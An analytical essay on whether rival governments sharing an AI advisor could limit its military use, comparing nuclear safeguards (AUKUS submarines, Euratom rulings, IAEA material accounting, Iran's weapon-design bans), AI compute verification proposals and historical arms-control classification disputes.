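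Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help, under a pact called AUKUS. It plans to have eight, with reactors that would arrive as sealed units containing weapon-grade uranium, enough to fuel them for about 33 years. Australia asked the IAEA for an arrangement in March 2023, and under the partners' agreement no nuclear material can be transferred until that arrangement is in place. Brazil opened talks in December 2021, under a similar article of a separate safeguards agreement. It is developing its own reactor and low-enriched fuel. Rauf expects each Brazilian boat to need at least three refuellings, so inspectors would have to repeat their checks each time.

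South Korea is the latest country to plan nuclear-powered submarines. The United States gave its approval at a summit on 29 October 2025, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025). Seoul published its plan in May 2026. The first boat should launch in the mid-2030s, with fuel enriched to below 20%, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported that by September the government had formally notified the Agency that it wanted talks under Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 14.

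The AUKUS partners made their legal case to the Board in a speech on 10 September 2026 (FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026)). They argued that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion, that paragraph 14 exists for exactly this use, and that the treaty permits transfers at any level of enrichment as long as they are not for weapons. They called China's standing agenda item on the subject "politically motivated".

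China has objected that no nuclear-weapon state has ever given a non-nuclear-weapon state weapon-grade uranium for submarines. It also says that governments disagree on what paragraph 14 means, so all member states should settle it together. Russia's envoy raised a similar objection a week after the British speech, calling the Australian fleet a serious challenge to nuclear controls, according to Life.ru's *МИД РФ назвал AUKUS вызовом для системы ядерного нераспространения* (2026).

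Tariq Rauf, who used to coordinate verification policy at the IAEA, thinks the exemption is a loophole whoever uses it. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf 2026), he warns that the three programmes will put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside safeguards. The IAEA treats 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium as enough for one explosive, so 4,000 kg would be enough for 160. But his total includes low-enriched fuel, which would have to be enriched further before it could be used in a bomb. A few months earlier, Rauf had written of tens of thousands of kilograms for Australia alone. Outside estimates of around half a tonne per reactor, or four tonnes for eight boats, fit the lower figure better.

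The AUKUS partners have the stronger legal case. The text and drafting history support them, and Rauf himself accepts that propulsion is a military use the treaty does not forbid. He worries that inspectors will lose track of the uranium for decades. The sealed Australian reactors reduce that risk, since a navy would have to cut one open to get at the fuel. Rauf suggests seals, cameras and checks in port to show that no reactor has been opened.

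China's argument about procedure is stronger. The partners say that a finished Australian arrangement will go to the Board for "appropriate action", but nobody has defined that phrase, and Rauf notes that it does not mean approval. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, wants more than paragraph 14 guarantees him. According to The Korea Times, he said in April 2026 that his inspectors must be able to check that South Korea's nuclear material is used only to power a submarine. He would need the navy's cooperation, since the Agency's agreement may not cover how a navy uses the material.

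Discussions continued in the autumn of 2026 without a settlement. On 4 November an independent Australian inquiry, whose commissioners included a former chief of the defence force, urged the government to drop the submarine purchase (Xinhua's *Inquiry urges Australian gov’t to terminate AUKUS pact* (2026)). The agenda for the Board meeting of 18 to 20 November had separate items on naval propulsion in Australia, Brazil and South Korea, as well as China's item on AUKUS transfers (ПРАЙМ's *Сессия Совета управляющих МАГАТЭ начнется в Вене в среду* (2026)). At that meeting Grossi presented his first report on the South Korean project. South Korean officials said that the Agency was "satisfied" with their cooperation so far and that technical talks would continue in 2027 (이's *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?* (2026)).

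### Euratom checks what the user declared

Six West European states signed the Euratom Treaty in March 1957, five months after the IAEA's statute. France was already working towards a bomb, so the treaty could not ban military purposes. Article 77 instead requires the European Commission to make sure that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users".

An inspector under this article checks whether a company or ministry did what it said it would do, not whether the use is peaceful. Putting uranium into a submarine breaks the rule if the uranium was declared for a power station, but not if the submarine was declared.

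Under Article 84, safeguards may not extend to material for defence needs once it is being specially processed for that purpose, or once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. This exemption has a more definite starting point than the one in paragraph 14. Uranium that will end up in a warship stays under inspection during ordinary processing.

The Commission later argued that these limits were narrow and that the rest of the treaty covered military sites. Its test case was Jason, a small training reactor that the Royal Navy ran at its college in Greenwich, London, from 1962 to 1996. When Britain dismantled Jason, the Commission complained that it had not received the data on waste disposal that Article 37 requires. The Commission reasoned that because the treaty has specific exceptions for defence, it must cover everything outside them.

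The European Court of Justice drew the opposite conclusion in April 2005 (case C-61/03). It held that military uses of nuclear energy fall outside the treaty. The court reasoned that if the drafters had meant to cover military installations, they would have included general rules to protect member states' defence interests, and the treaty has no such rules.

The second case concerned HMS Tireless, a submarine that put into Gibraltar in May 2000 with a leak in its reactor's cooling system and stayed for about a year. The Commission complained that Britain had not given the population the information about radiation emergencies that a Euratom directive requires. In March 2006 the Court also dismissed this complaint (case C-65/04), because a directive under the treaty cannot apply more widely than the treaty itself. The duty to inform people in Gibraltar under Euratom law therefore depended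 on whether the reactor was civilian or military, even though a civilian ship would have exposed them to the same radiation.

Neither judgment contains a test for telling military uses from civilian ones. The judges did not need one because the navy ran both reactors, although British universities also used reactors of Jason's type for teaching. A reviewer at the shared advisor could likewise treat every question from a defence ministry as military, but the ministry would then ask the industry department to send the question.

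A civilian-only rule would also reverse the incentive to use the label "military". Under Euratom the label frees a government from inspection, so Britain was happy to claim it for a training reactor. Under a civilian-only rule, a government that called its question military would get no answer. That European governments readily call their reactors military is therefore no reason to expect them to label their questions honestly.

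### Applying the narrow ban to questions

Members of a shared advisor could follow the NPT's example and forbid only help with a few kinds of weapon, such as nuclear explosives and biological weapons. Reviewers would find this rule much easier to apply than a ban on help with "any military purpose". They would approve the question about a quieter submarine pump without having to find out whether a navy had sent it, and a rival reading the log could confirm that the verdict was correct.

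But the narrow wording would also allow questions about better torpedoes and fighter engines, and requests for an invasion plan that used neither forbidden weapon. The NPT's negotiators could accept such gaps because they wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and a submarine reactor is not a bomb. The chemical weapons treaty also permits some military uses. Members of a shared advisor who adopted the narrow wording would have to give up the larger aim of preventing military advantage, and should tell their parliaments that they have done so. Some might still prefer that bargain to having no shared advisor.

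They might also try a version of paragraph 14, letting a member declare a question military but permitted and keep its contents from the other governments, but this would work badly. A submarine's fuel sits in one reactor and eventually comes back, when inspectors can compare it with the original declaration, but an engineer who has learned how to quiet a pump can use the method in any number of boats. Reports on quantity would also lose most of their value. The weight of the uranium outside safeguards limits how many bombs a state could make from it, but almost nothing could be learned from the number of secret answers, since one might matter more than a thousand others.

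A narrow ban can also miss technology that serves both permitted and banned purposes, as the South Korean plan illustrates. Arms Control Association's *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines* reports a concern that if South Korea enriched its own submarine fuel, it could use the same technology to make weapon-grade uranium. Enriching natural uranium to just under 20% takes about nine tenths of the work of reaching weapon grade. The United States has said it supports a process leading to South Korean enrichment for civil purposes, and Rauf recalls that South Korean scientists secretly enriched small amounts before 2004. A reviewer who refused to explain how a warhead works, but answered every question about enriching submarine fuel, would have revealed how to do the harder part of making a bomb.

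## Counting nuclear material instead of judging purpose

IAEA inspectors mostly check whether a government's plutonium is still where the government said it was, not what the government wants it for. Rivals could monitor a shared advisor the same way, without first agreeing on what "military" means, if something about its answers were worth counting.

### How inspectors keep the accounts

Inspectors treat a nuclear site as a set of material balance areas, whose boundaries run where someone can measure everything that crosses them. One area might be a storeroom and another a section of a factory. The operator records every delivery and shipment, and from time to time, typically once a year, measures everything inside. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the government's reports, then weigh and sample some of the material themselves. The work leads to one sum:

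material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and has 109 kg at the end. It should have 110 kg, so 1 kg is unaccounted for.

In a store of sealed fuel rods, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material should be zero, because inspectors can count the rods. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) treats any other result there as a problem to investigate. A plant that handles powder or liquid almost never gets zero, since some material sticks to the equipment and no measurement is exact. It can even seem to gain plutonium. In 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium, enough for eight bombs, turned out to be stuck inside the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan. Laboratory procedures can also cause a discrepancy. *Lessons Learned in International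 Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a small German plant where the operator filtered its samples before analysing them, so the analysis missed the plutonium in undissolved scraps of fuel.

To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This amount is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), 25 kg of the uranium-235 alone. The figures allow for manufacturing losses, so a skilled bomb-maker might need less in the finished weapon.

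### "For purposes unknown"

None of this requires an opinion about anyone's intentions, and the standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) was written so that the legal finding wouldn't either. Paragraph 28 sets the objective as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful activities to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". In a 1980 article in its bulletin, the IAEA called the last phrase very important in practice, because it means the Agency doesn't have to determine what a government did with the material.

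Without those three words, a government could admit that 10 kg of plutonium was gone and challenge the inspectors to prove that it went into a bomb. The evidence would probably be at a site the inspectors didn't know about. With the phrase included, taking the plutonium out of peaceful use without explanation is enough to count as diversion. Paragraph 19 of the same agreement shifts the burden of proof further toward the state. The Agency's board may report a state to the UN Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, even if they have not shown that one has.

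To plan inspections, IAEA analysts work out every technically plausible route by which a state could obtain material for a bomb. They do this for Norway as well as Iran, and the IAEA specifies that the analysis involves no judgement about whether the state intends to take any of these routes.

The system still depends on some judgments of purpose. Governments made one such judgment, in general terms, when they decided that plutonium and enriched uranium were dangerous enough to track in every non-nuclear-weapon state that joined the NPT. They could do this because nobody can make a nuclear explosive without such material and few civilian businesses need it. The older safeguards agreements, which cover only particular items, also require judgments of purpose. Under these agreements, the Agency still defines diversion to include use "to further any other military purpose", so an inspector who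 found a safeguarded reactor working for an army laboratory would have to decide whether the work was military. Even under the standard agreement, a state that wants to remove submarine fuel from safeguards must first declare the use under paragraph 14.

### How much plutonium the accounts can miss

Counting works less well at large plants, where a small percentage error is a large amount of material. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when a plant that extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel balances its accounts. For a plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. SRS Watch (2023), an American campaign site, cites the Japanese power companies' estimate that the Rokkasho plant would separate 6.6 tonnes a year at full capacity. The uncertainty there would be 66 kg, or about eight significant quantities.

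The 80 kg is a standard deviation, so inspectors can reliably detect only a much larger loss. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they raise the alarm when the unaccounted material exceeds 1.645 × 80 kg, or about 132 kg. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the true loss has to be twice that threshold, roughly 263 kg or 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything.

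Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) report a similar result, 246 kg, for a plant that takes in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* They complain that when the Agency found it could not meet its original detection goal, it adopted a looser one that it could meet with its instruments.

In theory, balancing the accounts more often makes a sudden loss much easier to detect. Over 50 working weeks the example plant handles 160 kg a week, and 1% of that is 1.6 kg. By the same reasoning, inspectors could then detect a sudden loss of a little over 5 kg, ignoring errors in measuring what is still in the pipes. Kuperman and colleagues recount a 1990 study by Marvin Miller of MIT that also found weekly inventories would be enough to catch the sudden loss of one significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have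 to estimate some of the contents while the plant is running, and those estimates also have errors.

Seals and cameras, which the Agency calls containment and surveillance, make up for some of this. If inspectors measure and seal a container, and the seal is intact a year later, they don't have to measure it again. Cameras can watch the pool where spent fuel waits, and radiation detectors at a doorway can detect plutonium leaving by the wrong route. Tampering with these devices is risky for a state that wants to avoid detection, so a thief would face more obstacles than the 6% suggests. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that cameras and seals cannot cover much of a reprocessing plant, because of its many pipes, valves and tanks. A broken seal also does not prove that material is missing, so inspectors have to go back and measure.

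Even a poor count has some diplomatic value, because two hostile governments can disagree about whether the error is 80 kg or 60 kg without discussing what either wants plutonium for.

### Iran and the work that leaves nothing to weigh

A government that wants a bomb needs a design as well as material, and it can do much of the design work without uranium. The IAEA ran into this problem in Iran. Its inquiry began in 2002 and 2003 with undeclared nuclear sites and materials, which inspectors could visit and sample. It then widened to alleged Iranian work on explosives, a missile warhead and computer models of a nuclear device. Most of the evidence for this work was documents, many supplied by the intelligence services of member states. Iran called important parts of the evidence forgeries and said that other work had civilian or conventional military uses.

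In its final assessment, published in December 2015, the Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. It found that some activities continued later, including computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device between 2005 and 2009. But it described the calculations as incomplete and fragmented, and noted that some of the modelling could also apply to conventional explosives. American intelligence had reported in December 2007 that Iran abandoned a weapons programme in 2003, according to a KTVZ timeline. Both findings could be right, depending on how much modelling counts as a weapons programme.

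The Agency found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with these studies. Even perfect accounts of the material would therefore have shown nothing wrong. Inspectors can normally rely on such accounts instead of judging purpose, but here they had to infer what the calculations were for.

The nuclear deal that Iran made with six powers in July 2015 tried to deal with both problems. Much of it was countable. Carnegie Endowment (2015) listed tasks such as monitoring the storage of surplus centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Section T of the deal's first annex was different. It banned four kinds of activity that could contribute to designing a nuclear explosive:

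- using or developing computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices
- developing systems that set off explosives at many points at once, if suitable for a nuclear device
- developing certain very fast cameras and other instruments for studying explosions
- developing neutron sources driven by explosives

A joint commission of the parties could allow exceptions to the bans on detonation systems and instruments for non-nuclear purposes, subject to monitoring. The ban on computer models had no exception, presumably because there is no innocent reason to simulate a nuclear bomb. Section T did not describe how anyone would check compliance with this ban.

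In 2017 this became a public dispute. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said that his tools were limited under Section T because Iran had not promised the same declarations and access there as elsewhere in the deal. Russia argued that checking the section was not the Agency's job, and the United States insisted that it was. Carnegie Endowment (2017) agreed with the United States about the Agency's powers and argued that the bans applied everywhere in Iran, including in oil exploration laboratories, which also use multi-point detonation systems. If the usual inspection powers failed, Section Q of the deal let the Agency demand access to any site, and a refusal could eventually bring back sanctions.

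That answers the legal question well, but not the practical one. An inspector who enters an oil laboratory can find a detonation system and ask what it is for, but a simulation program is a file that a scientist can keep on a laptop or delete before the visit. Parts of it might be standard code for modelling shock waves in metal. The right to enter every building in Iran would not help inspectors much unless somebody had told them which computer to search.

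Nobody is checking compliance with Section T now. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), Section T's restrictions would have continued indefinitely if the parties had fully carried out the deal, whereas most of the other nuclear limits would have expired. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran ended the monitoring specific to the deal in February 2021. France, Germany and Britain triggered the return of UN sanctions in August 2025, but China, Iran and Russia dispute the validity of that step. The political news platform Legis1 reports that a memorandum of understanding from June 2026 does not address the future of safeguards in Iran, and that the Agency is left with only Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement.

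Counting also requires access. The Agency had already lost track of parts of the programme by May 2025, and Iran barred inspectors from its nuclear facilities after the Israeli and American attacks that June, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025). Before the attacks, Iran had 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, as Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reported from an Agency document. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The inspectors knew how much uranium they had lost access to, but they could not have measured what Iranian scientists had learned about bomb design.

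### What the members could count

The inventory formula works because nuclear material can't be copied. If 8 kg of plutonium leaves a store, the store holds 8 kg less. But if an agriculture ministry passes one of the advisor's answers to the navy, the ministry still has the answer, so no inventory would reveal the transfer.

The members could still measure how many questions each government asks, how long the answers are, and how much computing time they take. To serve the same purpose as the significant quantity, one of these measures would have to rise and fall with the advantage a government gains.

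The number of questions is the easiest measure to manipulate, since an official can combine ten questions into one. Even if a single question were strictly defined, the total would mean little, because one answer on how to find submarines could matter more than a million about irrigation or tax forms.

Length looks more promising, because a short answer can carry only so much information, but a small number of short answers can still reveal a military secret. A yes-or-no answer picks one of two possibilities, so *n* of them can pick one of 2ⁿ. The oceans cover about 361 million square kilometres, and 2²⁹ is about 537 million, so if the advisor could work out where a rival's missile submarine was, 29 yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify the square kilometre it was in.

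A length limit would also block the wrong sample questions. A good plan for supplying 50,000 people after an earthquake might run to hundreds of pages. The recipe for a heat-resistant turbine alloy is a short list of metals and percentages with a few heating and cooling instructions. A description of how to make a submarine's pump quieter might fit in a paragraph.

Computing time measures how hard a question is for the machine. That difficulty has some connection with advantage, since a government gains little from an answer its own engineers could have found in an afternoon. But the number theory conjecture might take weeks of computing and be of no use to any army, while the advisor might diagnose the pump's fault in seconds.

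Limits on quantity would do some good. A government that wanted the advisor to write all the software for its air force, or to plan every day of a war, would need many long answers, and a tight quota would stop it. But that quota would still allow the single good idea about the pump. A quota low enough to prevent that would be close to zero, and would also prevent anyone from using the advisor to develop a vaccine.

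### What AI verification borrows from the IAEA

Researchers who study how states could check one another's AI have nevertheless turned to counting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework that the IAEA uses. Inspectors would have to establish that a state's declared uses of AI chips were as it described them, and that it had no undeclared uses. The IAEA has much the same two aims for declared and undeclared nuclear material.

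Compute accounting is the equivalent of weighing plutonium. A data centre records what its chips did, and inspectors compare the total with what the chips could have done in that time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also rerun part of the recorded work on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match.

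This could work for training a large AI model, which takes thousands of chips several months, but answering a single question takes far less computing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and inspectors can account for their time only to within 1%, as with plutonium in the example above. The chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so 876,000 could be used without inspectors noticing. If a hard question occupied eight chips for an hour, that would be enough for more than 100,000 secret questions a year.

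Baker and colleagues restrict their claims to large-scale use and warn that small-scale uses could go undetected because they fall within the measurement error of external sensors, such as power meters. Security features built into the chips, or devices that intercept the data passing between them, might detect these uses better, but much of that technology is unbuilt or untested. Scher and Thiergart also consider it difficult to monitor every use of a finished model.

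Baker and colleagues include "military limits" among the rules that inspectors might check, and suggest writing them as limits on data, such as a limit on training models with weapons data. They add that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military tasks, and leave open whether any given technical rule would achieve its political aim. Limits on data would work poorly for a general-purpose advisor, because civilian and military engines need the same metallurgy.

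The members of a shared advisor would have an easier job than nuclear inspectors because they would run the machine together at sites they all knew about. With trusted hardware, they might well be able to show that the log of questions was complete. They could then borrow the phrase "for purposes unknown" from the standard safeguards agreement and treat any use outside the log as a breach, even if the government responsible claimed that its questions were civilian.

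The members could use the log to establish beyond doubt that a government had asked about a pump on a certain morning, used nine seconds of computing time and received a forty-line reply, but they would still have to decide whether the government should have received that reply.

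## When rivals can tell civilian from military use

If a rival found a question in the log about a quieter pump, it would want to know whether the pump was for a warship. With some technologies, an observer can easily tell military from civilian use. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, for example, but an army and a farmer may fly the same small drone.

Almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, so the label "dual use" can't explain why states have managed to limit some weapons but not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) replace the label with two scales, distinguishability and integration.

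### How much to inspect, and what inspection gives away

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four criteria: whether the military version looks different, whether engineers develop it differently, whether its owners keep it in different places, and how long it would take to convert a civilian version to military use. If distinguishability is low, spies and satellites may not be enough to tell the uses apart, and rivals will want inspectors inside the buildings.

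Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It determines how much inspectors would learn beyond what they came to check. An inspector checking that a civilian drone factory isn't building armed drones may also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war and how the firm designs its power systems.

The two scales together give four zones. Vaynman and Volpe tested their predictions on 24 technologies, which they consider to be all the weapons and weapon platforms that states have used in the modern era. Some technologies changed zone over time, so the test covers 29 episodes.

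| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, such as long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements. | 16 episodes, such as warships and aircraft. States mostly reached agreements, with restricted inspections or none. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, such as nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, with intrusive inspections for those two. | 5 episodes, the "dead zone". No agreements except one without verification. |

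The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 and drones since 2006. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance.

Vaynman and Volpe scored 23 episodes as strongly supporting their theory, one as moderately supporting it, five as neutral and none as counting against it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they both rated the technologies and judged the outcomes themselves. Motor vehicles are a doubtful success for the theory. The data show only that no agreement to limit them exists, whereas states at least considered an agreement for the other dead-zone technologies that lack one. Vaynman and Volpe scored early firearms as neutral because states had other reasons not to limit them, and much the same could be true of motor vehicles.

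Nuclear technology is the most useful comparison for the shared advisor, because its civilian and military uses were hard to tell apart by all four signs and states accepted inspections anyway. The same enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. An American official wrote in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a nuclear plant, but that usually only an inspection could show what went on inside.

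Governments let inspectors into nuclear plants because the visits would reveal little beyond nuclear work. The plants usually stand apart from other industry and from most of the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but only in nuclear technology. They also saw an advantage in inspections, which would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb.

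### Rockets became easier to tell apart, and spacecraft harder

In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence already knew where the main Soviet space facilities were, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both missile and space-launch facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

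Over the next few years the two kinds of rocket diverged. Armies moved their missiles into hardened underground silos, while space launchers grew larger to lift heavier loads and still took off from well-known sites above ground. In the arms talks of the 1970s the Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

Other scholars credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that in a 1971 intelligence estimate, American analysts attributed their new confidence to differences in the rockets and their launch sites, not to better cameras. Both probably mattered, since a silo helps observers tell military from civilian rockets only if they can photograph it.

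Civilian and military uses of space technology became harder to tell apart over time. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American analysts were confident they could recognise a bomb in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civilian and refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check that it was.

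In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that the necessary inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian work in space. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

Poor relations between the superpowers don't fully explain this. They signed a treaty limiting missiles in June 1979, while their anti-satellite talks were stuck. They signed another in 1987, with elaborate inspections, during the last round of those talks. These comparisons are better evidence for the theory than the overall score, because the politics were much the same and the technology differed.

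### Why the theory only partly covers an advisor

The shared advisor is not a weapon, but Vaynman and Volpe studied only weapons and the platforms that carry them. They left out components (such as a rocket's fuel pump), technologies that improve weapons, support (such as communications), and the means of production. Much of what a government would ask the advisor is in these excluded categories.

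In an online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give quick ratings to twelve of the excluded technologies. They rate ten of them, including semiconductors, electricity, vacuum pumps and high-performance computers, as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No treaty limits these ten, so including them would have made the evidence for the dead zone look stronger. Vaynman and Volpe left them out because states had little to gain from mutual restraint in electricity, for example, so the lack of a treaty might have nothing to do with distinguishability.

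Placing the advisor in the dead zone is therefore an extrapolation. So is the paper's own forecast that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because the paper describes AI as an enabling technology. The reason for the exclusion also slightly favours the advisor, because states that had agreed to share it would already have found something to gain from restraint.

The appendix describes one attempt to sort the means of production. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to separate German factories' general machinery from machinery made especially for weapons. Many of the roughly 7,000 factories could make both commercial and military goods, and one firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under the guise of railway equipment. Even with the access of victors, which no member sharing an advisor would have, the inspectors found many machines impossible to classify.

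Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that civilian and military AI are "completely inseparable" because the same models, training techniques and hardware serve both. Dasdan contrasts this with nuclear programmes, which are partly separable because power stations use low-enriched uranium and bombs do not.

The contrast is too sharp, because civilian and military nuclear technology were also hard to separate, and inspection worked largely because it revealed little beyond what was being checked. Difficulty separating the two uses therefore doesn't by itself rule out control, although the problem is much worse for AI than it was for uranium because AI is spread through the whole economy. Dasdan also describes civilian and military AI as identical technologies in different "deployment contexts", but a difference in deployment was a large part of what made missiles recognisable.

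Some questions to the advisor are plainly military, such as one about warhead accuracy. But many of its answers have civilian and military uses that are almost impossible to separate. For example, a turbine alloy can be used in both kinds of engine, so inspectors could not identify a purely civilian version.

### Would a separate civilian copy help?

Members might try to separate civilian from military use deliberately, as engineers did with rockets for other reasons. They could run a second copy of the advisor in its own building, open only to health, farming and transport ministries. This would achieve little by the four signs. The copy would look the same and come from the same training. It would have different users and a different location, but an official could convert it to military use by typing a different question.

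A narrower copy would do better. A navy could learn very little about pumps from a model trained only to predict crop yields, and retraining it would take time. Rivals could then tell it from a military model, much as they told a space launcher from a missile. But it would no longer be a general advisor, and this approach would not suit every civilian subject. A copy specialised in vaccines would still contain a lot of information about viruses, and biotechnology is already in the dead zone.

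Rivals would also need proof of which copy was running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with an added processor that could let others verify what the chip has done and will do. Two blocs that distrust each other could each supply one of these processors, and the device would lock if their outputs did not match. If someone built such hardware, it might show that a ministry was running only the crop model, but it could not show what the ministry did with the answers.

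Extra copies also bring a risk of theft. Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the protected system. As one of several safeguards, they suggest testing perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a thousand devices were compromised, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but if only one were compromised, the chance of catching it would be 0.1%. Members who gave every capital its own copy of the full advisor would therefore rely heavily on the other safeguards.

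### What a shared log would disclose

A log that every member can read would make some military work easier to recognise. One question about a pump could come from anybody, but forty questions in a year about pumps, propellers, hull coatings and how sound travels in cold water would look like a submarine programme. A government could spread those questions across several ministries, but hiding the pattern would still take some effort because every member could read the whole log.

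The same forty questions would also tell a rival navy which parts of the submarine were too loud.

Civilian questions could reveal just as much. A government that wanted useful advice on its opening offer in talks over a shared river would have to explain what it was willing to settle for, and the neighbour it was negotiating with might also be a member. A plan to supply 50,000 people after an earthquake would need a list of bridges, warehouses and fuel stocks, which would also be useful to an enemy air force. Even a question about wheat could show that a government expected a bad harvest. Of the sample questions, only the one about the number theory conjecture would reveal almost nothing.

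Reviewers could remove such details before sharing a question, but they need those details to judge it. The earthquake plan looks civilian if it names a damaged city, and less civilian if all 50,000 people are in barracks. Vaynman and Volpe found the same problem in the dead zone. It may be worse for the log, since a single log would cover every part of a government's work.

Monitoring data can reveal more as analysis improves. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the theory to a different arrangement, in which the United States and China would monitor each other's large AI training runs. He warns that a government must consider what a rival can infer from the data today and what it may infer from the stored data with future systems. Members sharing an advisor would have an unusually strong motive to keep the log and study it again later.

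Daley proposes "filterable" monitoring, in which inspectors could separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side could check what the inspectors had kept. A small panel might read the questions to the advisor in confidence and tell the members only whether each had passed. This would disclose far less, but the members would have to trust the panel's verdicts without seeing the questions. Daley calls it conjecture that such filtering could work against a state.

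Governments have limited disclosure in other ways. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors counted weapons only at agreed ports. Inspections under the 1987 missile treaty ended after a set period. Those compromises were possible because inspectors could recognise a tank at a port, but a question may still be ambiguous to a panel that reads it without its background. Members could instead publish the log after ten years, when its secrets had lost some value, but a navy could have built the quieter submarine by then.

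### The weapons that were always somebody else's

All of this assumes that rivals who could see everything would agree on what they saw. In 1932, governments at the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva could not agree on how to classify weapons they all knew well.

On 22 April the conference asked its commissions to pick out the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians. It planned to ban or internationalise some classes of weapon. The League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932) records the replies. France, Poland, Finland and others said submarines were defensive. Spain agreed in general but considered those above 1,000 tons offensive. Japan thought size made no difference, and wanted any limit on its own boats to be at least 2,000 tons. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles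 barred from having submarines, pointed out that those who drafted it had treated them as offensive.

Hungary wanted to class the larger warships on European rivers as offensive. Its neighbours Romania and Yugoslavia, together with Poland, called them defensive, and the naval commission gave no opinion.

The land commission also failed to agree. Britain proposed to count armoured vehicles over 25 tons as offensive, while France would count only tanks of about 70 tons, arguing that nothing lighter could attack permanent fortifications. Some delegates objected that a country could turn farm tractors into fighting vehicles, but others thought this danger highly exaggerated. Gibson, the acting chairman of the American delegation, sent Washington a telegram with a colonel's account of why the experts could not even separate tanks from armoured cars (*500.A15A4 Land Armaments/91*). The colonel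 reported that the defeated powers wanted to abolish every weapon the peace treaties denied them, and that France wanted no restriction on mechanised warfare. In June the commission admitted that it could not agree unanimously on whether any single land weapon was offensive, according to the Auckland Star's *Land Armaments* (1932).

Offence is probably harder to distinguish from defence than military use is from civilian use, because the same gun can serve attacker and defender. But members would have the same motives as the delegates did to draw the line in their own favour. A member with a large navy would have good reason to class quiet pumps as marine engineering, and a member that feared that navy would class them as weapons research. More technical advice wouldn't settle the dispute if, as the Soviet delegation complained in 1932, the experts only expressed their delegations' wishes.

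One committee, made up of fourteen states, did reach a clear answer on chemical weapons. Rutgers (1932), in *Report to the General Commission*, recorded its unanimous view that these weapons threatened civilians. Its task was easier than the other committees' because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already restated a ban on using such weapons in war. The committee condemned the use of any harmful substance to injure an adversary, but left armies free to use disinfectants and medicines. It declined to sort chemicals into military and civilian ones, reasoning that a substance becomes a weapon only through its use.

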